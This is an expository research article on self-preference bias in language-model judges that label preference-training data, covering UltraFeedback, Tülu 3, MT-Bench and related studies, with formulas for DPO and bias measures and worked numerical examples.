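# Self-preference in AI judges that label response pools containing their own answers

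## How a model labels a pool of answers, and what counts as self-preference

A language model acts as a judge when it scores or ranks answers to a prompt, or picks the better of two. Developers use judges to compare models on benchmarks and to label training data for other models. When judges label training data, the answers often include their own. Researchers suspect that judges then show self-preference, which means rating their own answers higher than the quality of those answers warrants.

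The labels are used in preference tuning, a late stage of training. A language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus, then learns from example answers how to reply to a request (supervised fine-tuning). In preference tuning, it learns from comparisons which of two replies is better. Human annotators supplied the comparisons at first, but they are slow and expensive. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead, and some of the answers it scored were its own.

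### From prompts to pairs

Researchers collect prompts, often tens of thousands, and send each one to several models. The answers to a prompt form its response pool. A judge reads the pool and scores every answer. A script then keeps a high-scoring answer as the chosen response and a lower-scoring one as the rejected response, and drops the rest. The strong model whose labels, and sometimes answers, go into the data is called the teacher, and the model trained on that data is the student.

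To train Zephyr-7B, a small chat model from the company Hugging Face, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, kept two answers from each pool of four. They took the answer with the highest mean score as the chosen response and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. They drew at random instead of always taking the worst answer because they wanted variety and a harder task for the model being trained.

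Under this rule, only the top place matters. If a judge adds half a point to its own answer, nothing changes in a pool where that answer already led or trailed by two points. But if the answer was a close second, the extra half point makes it the chosen text, when it would otherwise have had a one-in-three chance of being the rejected one. Self-preference therefore alters the data mainly when scores are close, and how often that happens depends on how evenly matched the models in the pool are.

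### What a student learns from a pair

Zephyr learned from its pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO). The older approach fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss, applied to the language model itself, pursues the same objective:

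$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the student, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student from before this stage. Each fraction is the probability the student now gives a response divided by the probability the frozen copy gives it. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the scaled difference between the two fractions to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the chosen response's fraction grows relative to the rejected one's. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the student may drift from the copy. At the start, the student and the copy are identical, so the difference is zero and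 the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each training step then raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs the student still ranks in the wrong order.

The formula has no term for quality, and the judge's opinion affects it only by determining which text gets the subscript $w$. The effects of features that the two texts share largely cancel, so the student mainly learns what distinguishes chosen from rejected texts across many pairs. That difference may be correctness, but it may equally be a habit of phrasing.

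Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this with a deliberately crude feature of style, the number of sections with bold headings. Before training, their student, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 5.9 such sections per answer. The training pairs had three sections in the chosen response and two in the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which trains the student to imitate them, lowered the count to 4.4. DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. DPO lowered the count to 1.1 when the pairs were reversed and left it at 6.1 when both responses had three sections.

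The jump to 81 is an extreme case, because real pairs differ in many ways at once and no judge favors its own style as consistently as a rule about headings would. Still, it shows that a student can learn a great deal from a small difference in style if that difference always runs in the same direction. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a later study of reasoning tasks, distinguishes the gap in capability between the models that wrote the two responses from the gap in quality within a single pair. Self-preference would weaken the link between the quality gap and which response is chosen, because the teacher's text would sometimes be chosen when it is no better than the other response, or is worse.

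### Self-preference, family preference and self-recognition

Family preference is the same favour as self-preference, but shown to answers from models by the same developer or models trained on the judge's outputs. "Favour" here describes a pattern in the marks and implies no motive. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from that of others. A judge does not have to recognise its own text to show self-preference, or show self-preference to show family preference, though people often confuse these ideas.

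*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2025) measured judges' favour towards their own answers separately from their favour towards answers from related models. It modelled each judge's score as the sum of a constant for the judge's leniency, a constant for the aspect of quality under review, a multiple of the score that human annotators gave the same answer, a bonus for the judge's own answers and a separate bonus for answers from its relatives. Anthropic's Claude judges gave their relatives a positive bonus, but two of the three, Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, gave almost none to themselves. Meta's Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, and the Llama family showed no favour towards relatives. So a judge can favour its own answers without favouring those of its relatives, or the reverse.

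Self-recognition is also separate from self-preference. A judge may give higher marks to text it can easily predict, which usually includes its own, without recognizing that text as its own. A model that does recognize its own work could still mark it fairly, or even harshly.

An experiment by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, pulls the strands apart by removing prose altogether. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, many times over, and then graded one another's picks. The picks had no wording of their own but still carried a signature: a simple classifier named the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. When the judges saw no labels, their apparent preference for their own picks vanished after the researchers allowed for how good each model's picks were and how severe each judge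 was. (This result leaves out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks; with them in, a small preference remained, though a model that let the effect vary by judge found none with all ten.)

The researchers then labelled the picks by author, sometimes falsely. Judges scored picks labelled "your own selection" 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale than picks credited to "another language model", regardless of who had made them. A judge can therefore favour work labelled as its own without favouring its own unlabelled work. It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary answers, because removing the prose may also have removed the main thing that judges respond to.

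### Winning is not evidence

A judge's own-answer win rate is how often it places its own answer above a competitor's. In a ranking of $n$ answers without ties, a judge that puts its own answer in place $r$ gives it $n - r$ wins out of $n - 1$ comparisons. A high win rate may reflect self-preference, or the judge's answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model facing much weaker rivals can correctly prefer its own answer every time.

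A better method holds the answer still and changes the judge. The fixed-answer comparison takes one answer and compares the mark from its own model with the marks that other judges give that same answer. In the version for rankings that Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied to medical questions, with $J$ models that all write and all judge, it reads

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

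where $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, and rank 1 is best. In words, it is the average rank from the other judges minus the rank from the answer's own model. A positive value means that the model placed its answer nearer the top than its peers did. The quality of the answer drops out, since every judge is ranking the same text.

In a hypothetical example, eight models each write one answer and then rank all eight. Judge A ranks its own answer first, and the other seven judges also rank A's answer first. Judge B ranks its own answer fifth, while the other seven rank B's answer seventh on average.

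| | Rank from its own model | Average rank from the other seven | Own-answer win rate | Fixed-answer difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1 | 1 | 7 of 7 (100%) | 0 |
| Judge B | 5 | 7 | 3 of 7 (43%) | +2 |

Anyone going by win rates would suspect A and clear B. The fixed-answer comparison reverses that.

The same confusion appears in real data. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers in pairs, with no judge seeing its own. They first measured how much more each judge supported answers from its own family than answers from other families. By that measure, Alibaba's Qwen looked heavily biased (0.160) and Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, looked neutral (−0.004). But across the four families, the measure correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the family's answers. When the researchers instead compared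 how much different judges supported the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both scored 0.076. The first measure had overstated Qwen's favouritism because Qwen's answers were strong, and had hidden Yi's because its answers were weak.

The fixed-answer comparison can also miss self-preference or overstate it. No rank is better than first, so Judge A's difference could not have been above zero however biased A was. A difference of zero for a top-ranked answer therefore doesn't show that its judge is unbiased. Self-preference in the other judges can inflate the estimate. Suppose each of eight judges raises its own answer by one place. Each raise pushes another answer down a place, so the other seven judges rank an answer 1/7 of a place too low on average, and the formula gives 8/7 instead of the true value of 1. This error is small and shrinks as the pool grows, but in a pool of three it would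 be half a place.

### What to measure against

A fixed-answer difference shows that a judge labels its own answers differently than its peers do. To determine which of them is right, researchers also need a reference verdict, an outside measure of which answer is better. They have used human votes, checkable solutions and the verdicts of outside models.

People often disagree about which answer is better, so human votes are a noisy standard even for text that people will read, where they seem the natural choice. Two language researchers labelled 400 pairs for Awuni and colleagues and agreed on 266 of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.48. If a judge's answers are better and the human scores capture only part of the difference, the rest will look like self-preference. Differences in taste between the judge and people can also hide self-preference.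 Spiliopoulou and colleagues give the example of a judge that likes long answers more than people do but writes short ones. It could inflate the marks of its own answers and still appear unbiased.

Mathematics problems, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions have solutions that anyone can check, so a judge that prefers its own wrong solution to a rival's right one has clearly made a mistake. Much of what people ask a chat model can't be checked this way. Roytburg and colleagues focus on a subtler problem, which is that a judge that failed a question is poorly equipped to grade answers to it. If it votes roughly at random, it will often choose its own wrong answer without favouring it. They therefore measure how much more often a judge votes for its own wrong answer than for another model's equally wrong answer. For example, hypothetical rates of 45% and 40% would give a self-preference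 of five percentage points. This seems the right correction, and it means that older figures from checkable tasks need to be re-examined.

Outside models, from developers with no answer in the comparison, are inexpensive and can grade anything, but they may share faults with the judge under test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of a text, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Adding more judges does not remove a bias that all of them have. Reversing the order of the answers addresses only position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt.

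The fixed-answer comparison has the same weakness because it uses the outside judges as its standard. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physicians' review when they reported their results, and they acknowledge that a judge may sometimes prefer its own answer because it is clinically better. A check by Spiliopoulou and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. When they replaced their human scores with scores from models outside the families being compared, the estimates barely changed, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers.

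## GPT-4 labelling pools that contain GPT-4's answers: UltraFeedback and Tülu 3

UltraFeedback (2023) used GPT-4 as its only judge and also as one of the 17 models whose answers were judged. The pool consisted of two OpenAI models (GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT), Google's Bard, ten descendants of Meta's LLaMA and four other open models. For each of 63,967 instructions, Cui and colleagues drew four models from the pool at random.

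### How GPT-4 scored a pool

The researchers showed GPT-4 each instruction with all four answers in one prompt so that it would apply the same standard to each answer. GPT-4 gave every answer a score from 1 to 5 and a short rationale. It did this separately for four aspects: whether the answer followed the instruction, whether it was truthful, whether its confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it was helpful. A written guide described what each score meant.

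UltraFeedback ranks answers by the mean of their four aspect scores. Each score is a whole number, so the mean moves in steps of a quarter point and ties are common. Four answers make six pairs, so the 63,967 pools contain 383,802 pairs, but Cui and colleagues count only 340,025. The missing 11% are probably ties, which have no chosen answer. One extra point on one aspect would break such a tie, so slight self-preference would be enough to create a label where a fair judge would have left none.

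GPT-4 probably did not see which model wrote each answer. The scoring guide that Cui and colleagues print contains no model names, but they do not print the lines that present the answers. Tülu 3, a later project, adapted the template and published it in full, with the answers labelled only "text 1", "text 2" and so on. If the names were hidden, GPT-4 could not have shown the effect that Chae and colleagues produced with author labels, but it could still have favoured answers in a familiar style.

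The UltraFeedback paper mentions randomly switching the order of responses in its benchmark evaluations, but describes no such step for the scoring of the pools. The researchers knew that order can matter from testing SteamSHP, a model that reads two answers at once and picks the better one. It agreed with human preferences about helpfulness on 72.0% of pairs when the preferred answer came first, but on only 38.8% when it came second. If GPT-4's answer tended to appear in the same place in the prompt, position bias could look like self-preference or hide it.

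GPT-4 also influenced how every model answered. Before a model replied, the researchers gave it a principle to follow, such as admitting uncertainty or being helpful, drawn at random from a set suited to the source of the instruction. They wrote one example principle by hand for each aspect, and GPT-4 wrote ten more on that pattern. So one answer in a pool might hedge because the model was told to, while another might not. These differences should even out between models over thousands of pools, but they make it hard to tell whether GPT-4 marked its own answer fairly in a single pool.

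### Better answers or familiar ones

On average, the GPT models scored best on all four aspects. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the models' capability, and point out that larger models generally scored above smaller ones too. This suggests the scores do reflect quality, since a judge that ignored quality would not have sorted the models by size. But GPT-4 could still have added a constant bonus to its own answers, which would widen its lead without changing the order of the other 16 models.

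The researchers had guarded against a related problem, in which a student model learns the style of one model series instead of quality because all the good answers come from that series. They chose models of different sizes and training within a series, so that the same style would appear in both good and bad answers. This seems to work for the LLaMA group, which runs from the small Alpaca-7B to LLaMA2-70B-Chat. It works much less well for OpenAI, whose only entries were GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo. Without a weak GPT model, the pools contain few bad answers in the style that a GPT-4 judge would be most likely to favour. Some weaker models, including Vicuna and Alpaca, were trained on the replies of OpenAI models and may write somewhat like them. Including them weakens the link between that style and high quality, but it also adds more models related to the judge.

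GPT-4 did not favour its own answer in the example pool that Cui and colleagues present. The user asks when it is best to take vitamin D supplements. On instruction-following, GPT-4 gave Falcon-40B-Instruct a 3, itself a 4, and LLaMA2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B a 5 each. It explained that its own answer could have gone into more detail. The scores rise with length, as Falcon wrote two sentences, GPT-4 wrote two short paragraphs, and the two top-scoring models wrote more than that. A preference for detail seems to have outweighed any preference GPT-4 had for its own writing. But this is one pool, scored on one aspect, which the researchers chose as an illustration, and about 15,000 others contain an answer by GPT-4.

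### How much the make-up of the pools limits the damage

That figure of 15,000 follows from the sampling. If every model on the roster was equally likely to enter a pool, GPT-4's answer is in 4/17 of the pools, or 23.5%. The chance that a pool contains GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo or both is

$$1-\frac{15\cdot 14\cdot 13\cdot 12}{17\cdot 16\cdot 15\cdot 14}=\frac{116}{272}\approx 42.6\%$$

where the fraction on the left is the chance that all four draws miss both models. GPT-4 cannot win a pool that it is not in. However biased it is as a judge, it can supply at most 23.5% of the top answers.

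More generally, let $p$ be the share of pools that contain the teacher's answer. In those pools, a fair judge would put that answer first in a fraction $f$ of cases, and the teacher itself does so in a fraction $t$. Self-preference then raises the teacher's share of all top answers by

$$p\,(t-f)$$

Suppose a fair judge would rank GPT-4's answer first in 40% of the pools that contain one, and GPT-4 ranks its own answer first in 55%. Both figures are invented. The table shows the result under Zephyr's rule for forming pairs, which draws the rejected response at random.

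| GPT-4's answer as a share of all pairs | Labels from a fair judge | Labels from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, with GPT-4 in 4/17 of pools | 9.4% | 12.9% |
| Rejected, with GPT-4 in 4/17 of pools | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Chosen, with GPT-4 in every pool | 40% | 55% |
| Rejected, with GPT-4 in every pool | 20% | 15% |

If GPT-4 had an answer in every pool, this bias would produce the wrong winner in 15% of pools. With UltraFeedback's mix of models, it does so in only 3.5%, or about 2,260 pools. But the bias is just as strong in the pairs that do include GPT-4's text. In a student model's training data, that text would be chosen twice as often as rejected under fair labels, and 3.7 times as often under GPT-4's own labels.

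Cui and colleagues report each model's average score but not how often its answer came top, so their paper doesn't give the real value of $t$. Measuring $f$ would require marks from other judges, which the fixed-answer comparison also needs. With about 15,050 pools, a share near one half would have a standard error of only about 0.4 percentage points, so the dataset is large enough for a precise test.

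The 23.5% limit concerns the top answer, and Cui and colleagues also used the scores in a way that gives self-preference more room. They trained a reward model, UltraRM, on all the pairs that a pool yields, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward that the model assigns to a response, and $m$ is the gap between the scores of the two responses, which the researchers rescaled so that it never exceeds 1. The larger $m$ is, the further apart the reward model must place the two responses to reach the same loss. An extra half point for GPT-4's answer therefore has an effect even in a pool where that answer already had the highest score, though it would have none under DPO, which uses only the order of the responses. The researchers then trained a chat model, UltraLM-13B-PPO, by reinforcement learning against UltraRM, so a bonus in GPT-4's scores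 for its own answers could reach that model through the rewards. Other datasets diluted any such bonus, since UltraFeedback supplied 340,025 of the 749,702 pairs in UltraRM's training data.

### What the check against people could have caught

The UltraFeedback paper explicitly assumes that a strong model like GPT-4 is a fair evaluator. It warns that models may favour certain positions, lengths and styles, but does not list self-preference. The researchers compared GPT-4 with people, but their comparison could not establish whether GPT-4 favours its own answers.

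Three students compared 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, about as often as the students agreed with one another. But only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback. A pair drawn at random from its pools has a 2/17 chance of containing GPT-4's answer, so one would expect about 12 of the 100 to contain it, which is too few to reveal a bias of 15 points.

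The other 300 pairs came from three benchmarks on which Cui and colleagues compared UltraLM-13B-PPO with older OpenAI models, so they are relevant to whether GPT-4 favours models from its own family. Such favouritism should have lowered UltraLM's win rate, but on average GPT-4 gave UltraLM a win rate of 67.3%, compared with 64.3% from the students and a higher rate than either from Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4 and the students differed more on two of the benchmarks, in opposite directions. On Evol-Instruct, GPT-4 preferred gpt-3.5-turbo's answer in 34.1% of comparisons and the students did so in 14.3%. On UltraChat, GPT-4 preferred it in 21.9% and the students in 34.1%.

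I would not read much into either gap, because GPT-4 had ties to both models. UltraLM-13B-PPO was trained to earn high rewards from a model trained partly on GPT-4's scores, and the other model came from OpenAI. A preference for text shaped by GPT-4's labels and a preference for text from OpenAI would shift the totals in opposite directions, so the totals cannot separate their effects.

### The same arrangement a year later

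In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) reused UltraFeedback's design with newer models. Tülu 3 is a family of chat models that the Allen Institute for AI trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with the data. As the judge, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored four answers to each prompt on the same four aspects. The researchers then formed pairs as for Zephyr, but required the rejected response to have a lower mean score than the chosen one.

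GPT-4o also wrote some of the answers. It was the only OpenAI model among the 22 outside models on the roster, which no longer included gpt-3.5-turbo. If all 22 were equally likely to enter a pool, GPT-4o's answer would be in 4/22 of the pools, or 18.2%. With the invented rates of 40% and 55%, its share of top answers would rise from 7.3% to 10.0%, a little less than in UltraFeedback. The list of models doesn't specify which version of GPT-4o wrote answers, so it may have been a slightly different release from the one that judged them.

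For some prompts, one of the four answers came from the model being trained, as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Lambert and colleagues found that including such answers improved the model's benchmark results. It also makes GPT-4o less likely to judge its own answers. If the other three answers came from the outside models, the chance that one of them was GPT-4o's falls to 3/22, or 13.6%. However, the trained model's data included GPT-4's replies from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, so GPT-4o may still have been judging answers similar in style to those of an OpenAI model.

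The newer roster probably produced more pools in which the top answers had similar scores. Two of its models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, averaged 74.1 and 72.8 on the project's own benchmarks, while GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the judge, averaged 69.6. Self-preference changes a label only when the scores are close, so GPT-4o could have changed labels in a larger share of the pools it was in than GPT-4 did, even though it was in fewer of them. The roster still had weak models, such as Falcon 7B, against which self-preference would rarely have changed the label.

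The published template hides the models' names and instructs the judge to evaluate each text separately, though the judge sees all of them together. It inserts the answers in list order, so any protection against position bias depends on shuffling the list beforehand.

Lambert and colleagues did compare judges. They took 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback with their answers, had five models label them, and trained a student on each set of labels. The students' benchmark averages were nearly the same:

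| Judge | Student's benchmark average |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 |

The whole spread is 0.7 points. As a rough comparison, changing only the random seed moved the average score of the project's 8B model by up to 0.3 points at the supervised stage. The researchers chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap per request and fast in batches.

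This comparison could not have exposed self-preference, because the models in UltraFeedback's roster are older than all five judges, so no judge had an answer of its own in the pools. The test does suggest that an outside judge would have worked almost as well for the project, since Llama 3.1 405B finished a tenth of a point behind GPT-4o. But the Tülu 3 roster included three Llama models, and the student was also built on Llama, so that judge could have favoured answers from related models.

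Neither project reports a test of whether the judge favoured its own answers.

### How later projects reuse the labels

Both datasets are still widely used. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five open preference datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm* and described them as essential building blocks for many open models. Tülu 3's data gave the best average results of the five for both of the models they first trained on each set.

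They also checked the labels with FsfairX, a reward model that was not used to make them. In UltraFeedback, Tülu 3's data and two of the other datasets, FsfairX scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The labels on the other 20–30% are not necessarily wrong, since some pairs contain nearly identical answers and a reward model has its own biases. FsfairX was trained on a mixture of preference datasets, and if GPT-4 labelled some of those, the check is not fully independent.

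Self-preference of the invented size would put GPT-4's answer wrongly on top in 3.5% of UltraFeedback's pools, so it could explain only a small part of that dispute. It might still matter more than its size suggests, because it favours the same model's text every time, while random errors tend to cancel out over many pairs. The bold-heading experiment by Geng and colleagues showed how strongly a small difference can affect a student model when it is always in the same direction. Counting the disputed pairs by which model wrote each response would show whether they are concentrated on GPT-4's text.

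Djuhera and colleagues then built a new mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets. One of their criteria for keeping a pair was that the reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. This second check on the teacher's labels should remove some of the pairs in which GPT-4 favoured its own answers, provided the reward model does not favour them too.

Another option is to keep the teacher's labels and remove its answers. Geng and colleagues did this to UltraFeedback, though their aim was to test whether a model can learn from answers weaker than its own. They discarded every answer from GPT-4 and any other model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human votes. DPO on the remaining pairs still raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average benchmark score from 57.8 to 59.0. This shows that UltraFeedback's labels remain useful without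 GPT-4's answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of those answers, because the filter removed all the strong models together. For Tülu 3's prompts, they replaced the judge with a rule based on model size, which saved an estimated $10,000 in labelling by GPT-4o.

UltraFeedback's setup is still easy to repeat. Argilla, which makes data annotation tools, includes UltraFeedback's rating prompt as a ready-made step in its distilabel library, and the example for that step uses an OpenAI model as the rater. That model rates its own answers if the user also chooses it to write some of the answers in the pool.

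## GPT-4's verdicts compared with human votes on chatbot answers

The human check on UltraFeedback probably included only about a dozen pairs with an answer by GPT-4. Two other studies had far more human votes on GPT-4's answers, and both tested whether GPT-4 rated them more highly than people did.

### The study that named the bias

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude-v1, and the open models Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. Language models judged the same pairs. To limit position bias, the researchers showed the judging model each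 pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. They also used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply.

The researchers then compared each model's win rate under each judge with its win rate under the human voters, which is a fixed-answer comparison with people in place of the other judges. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues called the effect they were looking for "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology.

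"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" could not determine whether the judges favored their own answers. The judges also gave some other models higher win rates than people did, the data were limited, and the differences were small. A controlled test would present the same answer in another model's style, which the paper describes as hard to do without changing the answer's quality.

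Claude-v1's figure is larger than GPT-4's but less reliable. When the researchers gave Claude-v1 two very similar answers in both orders, it chose whichever came first in 75% of cases and gave a consistent verdict in only 23.8%, compared with 65% for GPT-4. Inconsistent verdicts count as ties, which the win rates exclude, so Claude-v1's win rate is probably based on fewer verdicts than GPT-4's.

The paper's main finding was that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter on 85% of first-turn answers, and two human voters agreed on 81%. But GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The high average is therefore a poor guide to its agreement on close calls, where self-preference matters most.

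### A bias score from human votes

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first released in 2024) used a larger set of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with a user's request, two models' replies and a human vote. Eight of the models in the data served as judges. The researchers measured the probabilities each judge gave to the verdicts "A" and "B", then swapped the order of the replies, measured again and averaged the two results.

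Their measure comes from research on fairness in classifiers, where "equal opportunity" means that a classifier recognises deserving cases equally often in every group. Here the deserving case is the answer that people preferred, and the groups are the judge's own answers and everyone else's. For a pair of answers numbered 0 and 1, let $Y$ be the one people preferred, $Y'$ the one the judge preferred and $S$ the one the judge wrote. The bias is

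$$\text{Bias} = P(Y'=1 \mid S=1,\, Y=1) - P(Y'=1 \mid S=0,\, Y=1)$$

The first term is how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer its own answer. The second is how often it agrees when they prefer the other answer. A score of 0 means that the two rates are equal, and a score near 1 means that the judge almost always picks its own answer, whatever people think. GPT-4's counts were:

| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer | Total |
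|---|---|---|---|
| People chose GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 |
| People chose the other answer | 160 | 118 | 278 |
| Total | 2,012 | 226 | 2,238 |

GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 votes for its own answer (0.945) but with only 118 of the 278 votes against it (0.425). The difference, 0.520, is the highest score among the eight judges.

People chose GPT-4's answer in 87.6% of the pairs and GPT-4 chose it in 89.9%, a difference of 2.3 percentage points. If these pairs were training data, replacing the human votes with GPT-4's verdicts would make GPT-4's text the chosen response in 52 more of the 2,238 pairs. The bias score is much larger than this difference because it gives the 278 votes against GPT-4 as much weight as the 1,960 votes for it.

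Wataoka and colleagues also report a score that does not use the human votes. It is the share of pairs in which a judge picks its own answer minus the share in which it picks the other one. This is the own-answer win rate on a different scale, and the researchers warn that it does not account for quality.

| Judge | Bias against human votes | Score without human votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.520 | 0.749 |
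| Vicuna-13b | Clearly positive | 0.382 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Near zero | 0.191 |
| Koala-13b | Clearly positive | 0.175 |
| Vicuna-7b | Near zero | 0.052 |
| oasst-pythia-12b | Negative | 0.006 |
| stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b | Negative | −0.032 |
| dolly-v2-12b | Negative | −0.069 |

### How a fair judge could get a high score

The measure treats each human vote as correct, but the votes are noisy. When one model usually wins, the noise alone can produce a high score.

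Take a hypothetical judge whose answer is the one most people would prefer in 900 of 1,000 pairs. One human vote in ten goes against the majority's taste, and so does one of the judge's verdicts in twenty, regardless of who wrote the answers. Two people would then agree 82% of the time, and the judge would agree with a person 86% of the time, close to the 81% and 85% that Zheng and colleagues measured. The expected counts are:

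| | Judge chose its own answer | Judge chose the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chose the judge's answer | 770 | 50 | 820 |
| People chose the other answer | 90 | 90 | 180 |

This judge has no self-preference, yet its score is 770/820 − 90/180, or 0.44. Half of the 180 votes against it are on pairs where most people would have preferred its answer, and the judge is nearly always right to disagree with those votes. It also gives itself a win rate of 86%, four points more than the voters do, only because its verdicts are more consistent than theirs. Some of the 10% gap on MT-Bench could have the same cause.

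With evenly matched models, the same errors would give a score of zero. For a model whose answer is better in only 100 of the 1,000 pairs, they would give −0.44. This may partly explain why GPT-4 has the highest score and some weaker models have negative ones.

In the real counts, GPT-4 disagreed with the human vote 160 times in its own favour and 108 times against itself, a gap too large to be chance. Self-preference would produce such a gap, but so would stray human votes. One vote per pair isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart, so the counts don't establish whether GPT-4 was fair. Several votes per pair would help, since a majority's choice is steadier than one person's.

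Repeated voting would not remove preferences that most voters share. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for inspecting evaluation results, uses the MT-Bench votes as an example. It finds that GPT-4 seems to prefer its own answers, but also that both human annotators and model judges tend to prefer longer answers. A judge that cared less about length than people do would differ from them without favouring any model. The human votes were not always firm either. When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's reasoning on pairs where they had disagreed with it, people called the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may have corrected a mistake, or a fluent explanation may have swayed them.

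An example from Wataoka and colleagues shows how hard such disagreements are to classify. Asked for a list of "the blue items", GPT-3.5-Turbo listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings and then gave a similar list. The human voter and GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred the plain list, while GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Neither answer contains a factual error, so the disagreement is over whether the caveat was worth including.

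### Perplexity and the familiarity explanation

The judges did not see who had written each answer, so Wataoka and colleagues looked for something in the text itself that could lead a judge to favour its own work. They suspected familiarity, which they measured as perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, perplexity is

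$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A text's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. A model builds its answers largely from tokens it gives a high probability, so its own text should usually have low perplexity. The researchers found that this was true on average for every judge they could test.

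Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then calculated how often the judge and people chose a given answer at each level. Most of the judges chose the more predictable answer more often. Four of them (oasst-pythia-12b, Koala-13b and both Vicuna models) leaned towards it more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from the rest. At the same difference in perplexity, all but two of the six judges, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. They conclude that a judge favours its own answers essentially because the text is familiar to it.

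However, the comparison between a judge's own answers and other answers matches them on perplexity but not on quality. If people liked a judge's answers less than other equally predictable answers, a judge that chose both equally often would still be favouring itself. Oasst-pythia-12b had a negative bias score, even though it favoured predictable text more than people did and its own text was more predictable to it. Either familiarity was not enough to produce self-preference in that judge, or the score failed to detect it, which could happen with a model whose answers usually lose.

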